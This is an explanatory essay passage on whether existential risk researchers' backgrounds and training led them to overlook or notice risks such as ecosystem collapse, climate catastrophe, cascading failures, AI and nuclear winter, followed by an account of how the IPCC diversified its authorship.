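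The wording of the question may matter as much as who answers it. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) drew on a survey of the Forum's network of business, government, academic and civil society figures in August and September 2025. The groups broadly agreed about the next two years, and all saw economic confrontation between states and misinformation as key risks. None put biodiversity loss in its top ten, although biodiversity decline came sixth in the UN survey. The surveys had different respondents and were more than a year apart, but the shorter time horizon probably explains much of the contrast, because ecosystems usually decline slowly.

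The Forum also asked more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about the most severe threats to their own countries over the next two years. Such a survey can show whether executives in Kenya and Germany worry about different things, but it reveals little about how people there would rank threats to humanity, or about what non-executives think.

### Priorities among effective altruists

About 1,850 people rated causes in the *EA Survey 2024*, which drew a self-selected sample of the effective altruism movement. AI was the top priority for 35% of them and global health and poverty for 30%. Women and non-binary people rated climate change and mental health higher than men did, and Ballan notes that they also rated global poverty higher. Men would give slightly more of the movement's resources to longtermist causes. How people would divide the resources did not differ substantially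 by race.

Engagement mattered much more. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%.

Elsey and Moss reported in *EA Survey* that men and white respondents leaned more towards longtermist causes in the 2022 round, though the effect of being white was slight. The 2024 results were weaker, but the two rounds measured this leaning differently, so the change doesn't show that the groups have converged.

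Some of the gender differences seem to be more about attitudes to uncertainty than beliefs about particular dangers. In 2022, men were more comfortable than women with projects that were unlikely to succeed but had a very large payoff, and more willing to accept a greater chance of achieving nothing. A man and a woman could therefore agree about the probability of an engineered pandemic but disagree about whether to fund a project with a tiny chance of preventing one. Men were also less likely to say they had learned a lot from members with other priorities.

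Rethink Priorities found that the gender gap in support for longtermist causes was absent among more engaged members in 2020, but engaged women and non-binary people still gave higher ratings to near-term causes than engaged men did. Recruiting more women might therefore have kept poverty and mental health higher on the movement's agenda without reducing its concern about extinction.

Countries differ little on average. In 2024, British respondents leaned about 0.18 points more towards longtermist causes than American respondents did, on a measure with a standard deviation of around 1 in each country. But a few countries, such as India and the Philippines, differed noticeably from the general pattern. Few respondents live in poorer countries, so the average could hide real differences between those countries and the rest.

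### Persuasion and departure

Engaged members could hold similar views because the movement persuades newcomers or because those who disagree leave. There is some evidence for both. In the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future. In the same year, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in the movement.

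A movement can recruit widely and still remain like-minded if most newcomers either come to agree or leave. Its leaders may be even more committed to the shared view than its members. In Rethink Priorities' survey of winter 2023–24, members would have given a smaller share of resources to AI and other existential risks, and a larger share to global health, than people at a 2019 forum for the movement's leaders. The comparison is rough because the surveys were four years apart.

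Persuasion is not necessarily a problem, since someone who joins to fight malaria and then decides that pandemics matter more may have heard a good argument. Members leaving is more worrying because it removes possible critics. To separate the two, David Moss, who helps run the survey, suggested estimating how often members switch causes and checking whether near-term causes lose more supporters within each cohort than switching can explain.

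### Specialists and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, 89 of them experts and 80 superforecasters. Many of the experts specialized in a particular risk, while the superforecasters were generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

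The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of structured debate brought the two groups only slightly closer. Both had considered the danger at length, so they disagreed about how likely it was rather than one group having missed it.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts answering questions in their own area were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

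| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| AI gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The experts predicted climate technology less accurately than the superforecasters did. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure. The actual amount was 10,000 tonnes.

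Both results could be explained if specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly. That expectation would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. A panel of only AI specialists could therefore share a bias that happened to improve its forecasts in this period, and its members would have difficulty telling that bias from insight.

The results don't settle who is right about extinction. The correlations between people's accuracy on short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' large errors on AI are a reason to give less weight to their low estimate of AI risk, but someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve could still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

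The tournament's results support combining people's judgements. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast, though it did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The tournament compared specialists with generalists, so it can't show whether a panel of ecologists, historians and engineers would forecast better than a panel of philosophers.

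### Which dangers come to mind

Most of this evidence comes from people rating risks on a list someone else wrote. For the UN survey, analysts collected more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports, and a series of assessments and consultations reduced them to 28. A danger missing from all those reports had little chance of reaching the respondents. *Gendered Risk Perceptions Associated with Human-Wildlife Conflict* points out that some studies of risk perception mainly reflect men's experiences and treat women as a comparison group. Such a study could find that women rate the listed hazards higher than men do, but miss the hazards women would have added.

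Flynn and colleagues' survey asked respondents whether there were serious environmental health problems where they lived, which comes closer to measuring what people notice. Of white respondents, 45% agreed, compared with about 65% of nonwhite respondents. Direct experience may explain the gap, but local pollution is very different from extinction, and respondents were not asked to name the problems.

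In its 2020 survey, Rethink Priorities asked effective altruists to name causes missing from the survey's list. Analysts sorted the 442 usable answers into 41 categories. The most common specific suggestions were protecting democracy from authoritarianism and improving how institutions make decisions. Others included reducing inequality and preventing suffering on a vast scale. So even a fairly like-minded movement can think of concerns beyond its standard list, though many of these were already familiar to its members.

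The published results don't compare the suggestions by gender, race or country, and most categories probably contained too few answers for a useful comparison. A better test would ask people from many countries and professions, before they saw any list of risks, to describe how a global catastrophe might happen. Researchers who didn't know who wrote each answer could then check for plausible dangers the field hasn't studied. If these came mostly from people the field rarely recruits, that would be much stronger evidence than any difference in ratings that the field's make-up causes it to miss risks.

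## Whether the field has overlooked risks

Existential risk researchers were slow to study how failures spread through connected systems, and their training probably explains part of the delay. Other gaps are weaker evidence that homogeneity distorts the field's work. The field publishes few papers on nuclear war mainly because another group of scholars already writes them. It has studied climate change at length, though its low ranking of that danger is disputed. The same small, homogeneous group also worried about advanced AI long before most universities and governments did.

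Neglect of a risk is evidence of a problem with the field's make-up only if outsiders recognised the risk at the time and the field did not. The researchers' training or background must also explain the neglect better than other causes, such as a deliberate decision to leave the subject to someone else. This second condition is harder to establish, because researchers rarely write down why they did not study something.

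### Nuclear war and ecosystem collapse

About a quarter of the field's papers each year concern AI, but nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Jehn and colleagues found so little on ecosystem collapse that they call it "surprisingly under-researched". Asteroids and comets are also missing, but that gap is easier to defend because research has shown that a large impact is unlikely any time soon.

Nuclear war lacks its own cluster partly because the search method misses work that never uses the field's terms. Even a paper that Jehn co-wrote, on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, did not qualify. Many of the food-security papers that did qualify give nuclear war as a reason for the research. Jehn and colleagues think the subject is missing mostly because it has had its own research community since 1945, long before anyone spoke of existential risk. War between great powers may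 be a more genuine gap. The team found no paper that explicitly examined it as a global catastrophic risk, although political scientists have studied such wars for decades.

Existential risk researchers also mention ecosystem collapse but seldom study it. It appears in the Cambridge centre's 2018 list of catastrophes, and a 2023 literature review found it among the eight hazards that researchers in the field mention most often. Jehn and colleagues suggest that here too, an older community had already taken up the subject.

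Effective altruists would add that they choose topics partly by neglectedness, meaning how little attention a problem gets from others. Someone who follows this rule will choose a subject with a few dozen specialists over one with thousands. The field's literature will then look lopsided even if its researchers have a balanced view of the dangers, because they are trying to fill gaps in society's overall efforts.

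This is a good defence of the small number of papers on climate science. It works less well for ecosystem collapse, because ecologists who study species loss don't usually ask whether it could kill a large share of humanity. That question should attract researchers under the field's own rule. Halstead (2022), in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, gives a different reason to set it aside, concluding that the risk of ecosystem collapse destroying global agriculture is minimal. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) is more pessimistic, warning that such a collapse would undermine food and water supplies and that coral reefs may cease to function within a decade. Both could be right, since the loss of the reefs would harm many people without ending farming.

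More varied institutions can also concentrate on one danger. The United Nations has members from almost every country, but Jehn and colleagues cite a search of its digital library in which 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war, while other hazards hardly appeared. The UN's long involvement in disarmament probably explains this focus better than its staff's backgrounds do.

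### Climate catastrophe

Critics say the field ranks climate change too low, but the field's researchers have not overlooked it, since it is the second-largest topic in their literature.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that scientists know dangerously little about the worst outcomes of climate change. They give four reasons for concern:

- Changes in climate contributed to the collapse of past societies and to all five of the mass extinctions they consider.
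- Warming could set off other catastrophes, such as wars or epidemics.
- Food shortages, lost land and financial damage could strike together and cause several systems to fail at once.
- A hotter world would find it harder to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war.

In one scenario with medium-high emissions, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Many of these places are in states that are already unstable.

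Halstead, who wrote his report as research for a book on longtermism, defends the low ranking. He puts the most likely warming under current policies at about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C. He built several models of how warming might directly cause human extinction and struggled to get the probability above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to get above 1 in 1,000. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reached a similar view. A reader commenting on its *Climate change problem profile* quoted a guess of about 1 in 1,000 at most for climate change's indirect contribution. The charity considered this contribution less than a tenth as likely to cause extinction as nuclear war or pandemics. The reader asked for more detail on the basis for that claim.

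Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues are interested in any event that kills a quarter of humanity and severely disrupts systems such as the food supply. Halstead is mainly interested in extinction, permanent collapse and other lasting damage to the future. A famine that killed 2 billion people but was followed by a full recovery would be a global catastrophe by Kemp and colleagues' definition, but might hardly affect Halstead's estimate.

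They also treat indirect effects differently. Halstead's model of these effects is mainly about war between great powers, and he warns that many of the numbers have almost no research behind them. Kemp and colleagues worry about many stresses combining, which is much harder to express as a probability. A low estimate from a model of one route to disaster is weak evidence about the others, but it is also hard to learn much from a warning about combined stresses that comes with no estimate.

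Outsiders disagree about climate catastrophe as well. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, accept that researchers should study it but think it already gets too much emphasis. The most extreme emissions scenarios, now widely considered implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent reports on climate impacts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Burgess and his colleagues also call the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people implausible, because it assumes heavy use of coal and no climate policy in 2100. They argue that exaggeration has its own dangers, citing the fears of overpopulation that helped lead to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

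In *Reply to Burgess et al.*, Kemp and colleagues object that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. They have a point, since a scientist can use an extreme scenario to estimate wheat yields without asking how hungry people or their governments would respond.

The best evidence against the view that the field's composition led it to overlook risks comes from *Climate Endgame*. Kemp and colleagues explain the neglect of extreme outcomes by the habits of climate scientists, who concentrated on the international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, feared sounding alarmist and had to agree on a common text for the IPCC. Complex risks are also harder to assess. Climate science is a much larger field than existential risk studies and involves researchers from many more countries. If climate scientists neglected the same outcomes, a shortage of women or Kenyans at Oxford is not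 needed to explain why existential risk researchers there neglected them too.

Values may still affect the ranking. Halstead accepts that climate change will do most harm in poor countries, and some people there might give that harm more weight than a small change in the chance of extinction. But they would be disagreeing with the field about what matters rather than pointing to a danger it had missed. Halstead also says his ranking would hold for someone who cared only about people alive today.

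### Cascading failures

Systemic risk is the possibility that one failure will spread until a whole system fails. Sociologists, ecologists and economists studied it well before most existential risk researchers did. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) found in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that the two lines of research still have only limited connections.

One illustration of the problem is a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each is less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they may all fall. Trade is similar. A country with a bad harvest can buy grain abroad, but a failure in several exporting countries can spread to everyone who depends on them.

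Their framework adds two ideas to hazard and vulnerability. Amplification is how the damage grows, for example when governments react to a food shortage by banning exports, which pushes prices up further. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. If a city's residents no longer know how to farm without machinery, they may never notice unless the fuel runs out.

The study of cascading shocks is the case that comes closest to showing an effect of the field's composition. The danger was knowable, since by 2015 several groups of scholars had described how shocks could cascade through the world economy. Existential risk researchers had done a little work on the subject. In 2013, for instance, Baum and colleagues described how a social collapse could interrupt an attempt to cool the planet artificially and cause sudden warming. But the field mostly studied one hazard at a time until about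 2018. Cremer and Kemp blame its "simplistic, threat-based models", which they say led it away from best practice in climate science and disaster research.

Training is a plausible reason for the delay, since ecologists and scholars of disaster law are more used to starting with the system a hazard hits than philosophers are. Researchers at the Cambridge centre, who came from a wider range of disciplines, led some of the field's early work on systemic risk. The work on volcanic pinch points came from a similar mix of disciplines. Cambridge is as elite as Oxford and nearly as close to London, so the contrast between them is evidence for the effect of discipline, not class or nationality.

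People who study systemic risk, in turn, rarely consider the worst outcomes, according to *Global systemic risk*, a page by the Cambridge centre CSER. They were trained differently from the philosophers and missed different things, which suggests that any specialised group will miss something. Even *Climate Endgame*, written by a mixed team, drew a letter from a scholar named Kelman about connecting with earlier research. *Reply to Kelman* agreed that the subject needs interdisciplinary work that builds on what already exists. No one knows how likely a cascade is to kill most of humanity, so it is unclear how much the field's ranking of risks would have changed if it had studied systemic risk sooner.

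### Early warnings about AI and pandemics

A few scientists worried about intelligent machines long before the field existed, but no research programme followed. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that such machines might eventually take control. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

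Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He then became worried about its dangers, and by the middle of the decade the institute was turning to them. Bostrom's 2002 paper covered AI only briefly, but Jehn and colleagues note that AI featured heavily in much of the early work on existential risk. Most institutions took far longer to address the danger. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, and the British government held the first international summit on AI safety that November.

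The field was therefore about fifteen years ahead of most governments. AI has since advanced even faster than most participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected, and few people now think the subject was a waste of time, though being early doesn't prove that AI will cause a catastrophe. A demographically narrow group noticed something that larger and more varied institutions had not. Demographics can't explain why, since the AI researchers who ignored the problem were also mostly men and often worked at the same universities. Interest in transhumanism is a better explanation, because people who hoped for superhuman intelligence had more reason than others to think about what it might do.

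The field has a weaker claim to have recognized the risk of engineered pandemics early. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, and American biosecurity experts ran an exercise on a deliberate smallpox outbreak in 2001, before Bostrom published his paper. Existential risk researchers and their funders mostly added a concern with the worst cases. In 2017, health-security researchers introduced the term "global catastrophic biological risk" to direct attention to such threats, and several other specialists welcomed it. The field may have taken these cases more seriously than most institutions did, but it learned about the danger from people already working on it.

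Insularity may have helped the warning about AI survive. An academic who wrote about superintelligence in 2005 could expect some ridicule and few grants. The field's researchers had their own forums and donors, so they could develop the idea for years without defending its premise to every sceptic. Zollman's models somewhat support this explanation, because in them scientists who hear from fewer colleagues are less likely to abandon a good idea after unlucky early results.

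Insularity protects bad ideas as well as good ones. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the organisers asked participants to estimate several risks of human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 5% each for superintelligent AI and for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. Nanotechnology has since almost disappeared from the field's list of leading dangers. Defending insularity by pointing to AI means choosing the group's most successful idea with hindsight.

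The useful part of the field's insularity was probably its independence, which came from patient donors and freedom from academic fashion. A group can have both without sharing a gender, nationality or moral theory. Nobody knows whether a more varied group would have reached the same conclusion sooner or talked itself out of it.

### Nuclear strategists

Civilian nuclear strategists were another small and uniform group of experts who studied a catastrophe that had never happened. Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, describes a year among them. In 1984 she attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons for 48 college teachers, ten of them women, then stayed on at the university centre for defence technology and arms control. She went to lectures, talked to analysts and interviewed graduate students. Almost everyone was male apart from the secretaries.

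Cohn found that the experts' language left some subjects out. They called dead civilians "collateral damage". They had no word for peace, and their nearest term, "strategic stability", refers to a balance of weapons. The men treated her as ignorant when she asked well-informed questions in ordinary English. They gave her long, detailed answers when she used their vocabulary, but she could no longer express her own concerns.

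One of Cohn's examples is an argument about missiles that carry a single warhead each. If it takes two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo, an attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys. By this count the attacker "ends up worse off", although it has devastated the other country and its own territory is untouched. Cohn understood the argument only when she realised it was about the fate of the weapons, not the people. The passage comes from a magazine article by the columnist Charles Krauthammer, so it may be better evidence of how far this way of thinking had spread than of how strategists reasoned among themselves.

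Cohn's account supports training as an explanation more than gender. She writes that mathematicians, economists and a few political scientists invented most of deterrence theory and judged it by its internal logic. She had arrived as a feminist critic of nuclear policy, yet after learning the theorists' language she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. She concluded that this could happen to "man or woman, hawk or dove". However, Cohn was one observer at one centre, and she opposed the policies she was studying.

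Later interviews give more weight to gender. For New America's *The "Consensual Straitjacket"* (2019), Heather Hurlburt and colleagues interviewed 23 women who had held senior posts in nuclear policy since the 1970s. Women held only 12% of leadership positions in nuclear security over that period, according to Souris, who worked on the project. The title comes from Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense. In remarks quoted by WestExec, she said women learn to solve problems by re-examining basic assumptions, and people in the nuclear debate did not welcome this. Another woman wanted more attention to how nuclear policies affect Indigenous communities.

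The women interviewed had worked in nuclear policy for decades, but the researchers did not interview a comparable group of men. Ms. Magazine's *What Four Decades of Women Working in Nuclear Policy Found in the Field* (2019) also reports that the profession's rigidity stopped everyone, not just women, from expressing all their policy ideas. This suggests that hiring more women would not by itself have removed that rigidity.

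Nuclear winter is a clearer example of something the strategists missed, despite more than thirty years of planning nuclear wars. In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, calculated that smoke from the fires after a nuclear war could block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists modelled the effect and predicted severe cooling. Harvests could then fail even in countries that had not been bombed. Kemp and colleagues credit the idea with galvanising public concern and disarmament efforts.

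The strategists' training helps to explain why they missed nuclear winter, since few economists or mathematicians would think to calculate what smoke does to the upper atmosphere. But natural scientists had missed it too. In 1975, a US National Academy of Sciences panel on the long-term effects of nuclear war considered dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not the smoke from burning cities. The discovery also drew on new research into dust storms on Mars and the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs. All seven scientists who published the 1982 and 1983 papers were men, so the discovery is evidence for bringing in other disciplines but not for demographic variety.

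### The cases compared

The table rates the evidence that a group's make-up explains what it noticed or missed.

| Case | What happened | Rival explanations | Evidence for an effect of make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Few papers use the field's terms | An older research community; the search method | Weak |
| Ecosystem collapse | The field named the danger but seldom studied it | Existing work by ecologists; a judgement that the risk is small | Weak |
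| Climate catastrophe | The field ranks the extinction risk low | Different definitions; disputed emissions scenarios; neglectedness | Weak, except perhaps for moral values |
| Cascading failures | The field took up the subject years after others | Specialisation, which also limited researchers outside the field | Moderate for discipline, none for demographics |
| Advanced AI | The field warned early | Independent funding; the foresight of a few individuals | Moderate for shared interests, which helped |
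| Engineered pandemics | The field followed specialists but stressed the worst cases | Existing work on biosecurity | Weak |
| Nuclear winter | Strategists missed it and atmospheric scientists found it | New research on dust and smoke; an earlier scientific panel also missed it | Moderate for discipline, none for gender |

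## How the IPCC widened its authorship and what that changed

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has made its authorship far more varied over 35 years. Women made up 8% of authors on its first assessment, from 1990, and are 46% of those now writing its seventh. The share of authors working in the Global South rose from 11% to 42%. Changes that the new authors caused in the reports are much harder to find, and some of the clearest changes came from governments instead. This record is relevant to existential risk studies partly because some scholars want a similar panel for catastrophic risk.

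The IPCC is a UN body with 195 member governments. Its authors assess published work and do no new research. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how people can adapt, and mitigation (ways to limit warming). A full assessment takes five to seven years.

### How the IPCC chooses its authors

The IPCC (2018) sets out the process in its procedures for preparing reports, which governments adopted in 1999 and had amended seven times by 2013. The main steps are:

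1. Experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the member governments then settle the outline, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations, which include UN agencies and universities, nominate experts.
3. A technical support unit drafts a list of authors. The Bureau, whose members governments elect to run the assessment, comments on the list and signs it off, according to the IPCC's guidance for authors.
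4. The authors draft the chapters. Coordinating lead authors run each chapter, lead authors write its sections, and contributing authors add specialist material.
5. Other experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second.
6. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the full report without debating it in that detail.

The Bureau has to aim for a range of views and expertise, a balance of regions and genders, and a mixture of newcomers and people who worked on earlier reports. Under the rule on regions, a team should have "at least one and normally two or more from developing countries", so a chapter with two Kenyans and thirteen Europeans would satisfy it. For chapters about a particular region, the IPCC should make every effort to find experts from that region.

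Ko Barrett, a vice-chair of the sixth assessment, told the news site Carbon Brief that these are aims, not quotas, and that scientific expertise comes first (Tandon, 2023, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*). The growth in Southern authorship therefore went well beyond what the rules required.

Most candidates first need their own government to nominate them. Adam Standring, a sociologist who studies the IPCC, told Tandon that some governments advertise the call widely and pass on the CVs, some make their own selection, and some nominate only people who are friendly to them. One African author never heard back from the national office and had to apply through an observer organisation. The French office told Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship who works in Paris, that competition would be extremely tough. She applied successfully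 through Algeria.

Authors also work from an outline that governments have already agreed on. For the seventh assessment's three main reports, governments did this in February 2025, about six months before the IPCC announced who would write them.

### What the figures measure

For the seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) chose 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees. The table shows the IPCC's figures alongside Tandon's counts, which are based on the location of each author's institution.

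| Assessment | Authors | Women (%) | From developing and transition countries, IPCC count (%) | At Global South institutions, Tandon's count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | about 100 | 8 | – | 11 |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 721 | 33 | 44 | 38 |
| Seventh (in preparation) | 664 | 46 | 51 | 42 |

The two counts of the seventh assessment's authors differ by nine points, mostly because many authors have moved abroad. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that half are citizens of Global South countries, but only 42% work in one. Of the 59 authors at British institutions, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. The IPCC's category also includes "economies in transition", mainly former communist countries, while Tandon counts the European ones as Global North.

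The gap between where authors come from and where they work is wider for a special report on cities due in March 2027. The IPCC says that 54.6% of its 97 authors come from developing and transition countries, but only 39 of them (40%) work at institutions in the Global South, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority women authorship*. The first figure is encouraging if the goal is to include people who grew up in poorer countries, but the second is the better measure if the goal is to build up research there.

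Africa still has only about 70 of the 664 authors, or roughly a tenth, although nearly a fifth of the world's people live there. Europe has more than 200. *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011), a statistical study of the first four assessments, found that 45% of countries, all of them developing or in transition, had never had an author. Countries were more likely to take part if they were richer, more populous or English-speaking, or if more of their people had been to university. Australia and New Zealand had about five times the global average number of authors.

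The 664 current authors come from 111 countries, so about 43% of the IPCC's members have none. Ho-Lem and colleagues reported a similar share in 2011, but they counted countries with no author in any of four assessments. The new figure covers only one, so the similarity does not imply a lack of progress.

### The American withdrawal

President Trump's memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (White House, 7 January 2026) ordered the country out of the IPCC and 65 other bodies. The IPCC replied that taking part is voluntary, with or without a formal announcement. A government has no formal way to leave and can only stop participating. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) reports that the United States had already stopped in 2025, when it missed a plenary meeting for the first time since 1988,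 nominated no authors and paid nothing.

American scientists mostly found another way to take part. Universities in the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC have observer status, so they can nominate experts directly, and philanthropists have helped pay for travel. The seventh assessment has 55 authors at American institutions, or 8% of the total, compared with 74 (10%) when the sixth began. Federal scientists were affected most. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, and that author was due to retire in April 2025.

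US funding is harder to replace, because the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. In 2024 it gave around $1.8 million, while Germany, the next-largest donor, gave $383,000, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*. But other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration stopped paying in 2017.

As things stand, the American government will also have no say in the wording of the new summaries. Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance's steering committee, stressed this loss in Rutgers University's *President Trump Pulls U.S. Out of Global Climate Treaty*. The country has kept most of its authors but given up its seat at the final negotiation, where even a small state with no authors can object to a sentence.

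The American workaround depended on wealthy universities and donors. If a poor country's ministry ignores the call for authors, its scientists can use the same rules, but they are less likely to have the support of an institution that knows how to use them.

### Being in the room

A task group on gender reported to the IPCC (2019) that women's share of authors had grown from below 10% to around 30%, but warned that numbers were not enough and called for efforts to give women a voice and opportunities to lead. In most reports since the fourth assessment, women have made up a smaller share of coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, than of lead authors.

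The task group surveyed 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies. According to Tandon, most respondents thought the IPCC gave men and women equal opportunities, but women and men reported very different treatment.

| Experience | Women (%) | Men (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else took credit for their ideas | 40 | 19 |
| Others ignored them because of their gender | 39 | 5 |
| Someone implied they were there only because of their gender | 29 | 2 |
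| Sexual harassment | 8 | 0 |

About a third of contributors replied, and people with a grievance may have had more reason to do so. That could inflate all of the percentages, but it would not easily explain gaps as wide as 39% to 5%.

Gay-Antaki and Liverman (2018) had found something similar in *Climate for women in climate science*, which draws on responses from more than 100 women who had been IPCC authors. Some felt well treated, while others said that colleagues did not listen to them. Many described barriers that had less to do with gender than with race, nationality, discipline or command of English. A woman from a poor country who spoke English as a third language might face several of these at once.

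Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group on physical science in the sixth assessment, told Tandon that authors from the United States and Europe were used to open brainstorming and would readily contradict a chapter's leader. Authors from some other cultures, particularly in Asia, considered this rude and waited to be invited to speak. She hired a company to train the authors in working together, and found the training useful enough to recommend it for all Bureau members. In the gender survey, only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully.

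### Same universities, same journals

Authors from different countries may have learned their approach to a problem in the same place. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues, 2016) traced the education and careers of the people who wrote the 2014 mitigation report. American and British institutions dominated their training, including that of authors from the South. A small number of authors regularly wrote papers together, which suggested that a close-knit group had particular influence over how the report defined mitigation. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and the humanities hardly featured.

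Corbera and colleagues concluded that wider geographic participation may bring in fewer new viewpoints than people assume. Existential risk institutes should expect the same problem if the people they recruit abroad have Oxford or Stanford degrees. Researchers trained abroad still know things about their home countries. A Brazilian hydrologist with an American doctorate, for example, has seen how Brazilian cities cope with floods. Their training probably has more effect on which models and methods they consider sound.

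Language and the cost of journals also limit IPCC authors. The IPCC conducts its proceedings in English, and Saheb said that the literature in its reports is almost exclusively in English, although its rules allow other languages. In her view, the biggest barrier for Southern experts is the cost of journals, because rich universities pay for subscriptions that poorer ones can't afford. The IPCC offers some authors access through the UN's environment programme, but she found the arrangement very complicated. Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique, said that African scientists are less likely to be selected as authors because they are less likely to publish in highly regarded journals.

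Lack of time also limits participation. It was the most common barrier in the gender survey (55%), followed by childcare (33%). Authors work as volunteers, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, tells prospective nominees. The IPCC supports travel for authors from developing countries, but it does not pay for the hundreds of hours of writing. Debra Roberts, a South African local-government scientist who co-chaired the group on impacts, saw participation fall during the long sixth assessment among those with the fewest resources, a decline that counts of authors at appointment would not show.

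Authors who finish their work on an assessment benefit from it. In the survey, 81% said that the work had raised their international reputation. Saheb also noticed that Bureau members had published with some of the people they chose. Working on one assessment may therefore help authors get selected for the next, which would favour countries that took part early. Newcomers still made up 53% of the sixth assessment's authors.

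### Whether the reports changed

The reports now cover equity, adaptation and Indigenous peoples more than the early ones did, but so does the research they assess. The change can be credited to the new authors only if a team with different members would have drawn other conclusions from the same literature, and there is little evidence that it would have.

Indigenous knowledge is the best-studied topic. In *Authorship in IPCC AR5 and its implications for content* (2012), Ford, Vanderbilt and Berrang-Ford checked the publications of 309 authors on the fifth assessment's report on impacts. Only nine had published on climate change and Indigenous peoples, and they worked on six of the 30 chapters. *Including indigenous knowledge and experience in IPCC assessment reports* (2016), by Ford and a different group of colleagues, found that the finished report had more Indigenous content than its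 predecessor, but that the coverage was short and general and largely ignored the history behind Indigenous peoples' situation.

This result fits the idea that a subject gets shallow treatment when few authors know it well, but there may simply have been little published research to assess. The studies measured what the authors had written about, so they can't show whether an Indigenous author would have handled the material differently from any other specialist.

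Gender is a weaker example of wider authorship changing the reports. The news outlet CarbonCopy reports that IPCC authors tried to include more gender-specific information over several assessments in response to calls for fair representation. If so, they were responding to outside pressure, and male authors could have done that too.

How authors are distributed across the reports is also poor evidence of influence. Women make up 52% of the author team for the seventh assessment's report on impacts and adaptation, which has the largest share of authors from the global South of the three reports. But the subject may explain this, since more women and Southern scientists may work on adaptation than on atmospheric physics.

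Mitigation scenarios are a stronger test, because the mitigation group has often had the highest share of Southern authors of the IPCC's three working groups. Yet Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman (2024), in *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, found that the scenarios behind the group's 2022 report kept large gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor regions until at least 2050. Modelling teams in a few mostly rich countries produce most such scenarios. Southern authors can criticise the teams' assumptions in a chapter, but they can only assess scenarios that someone has already modelled.

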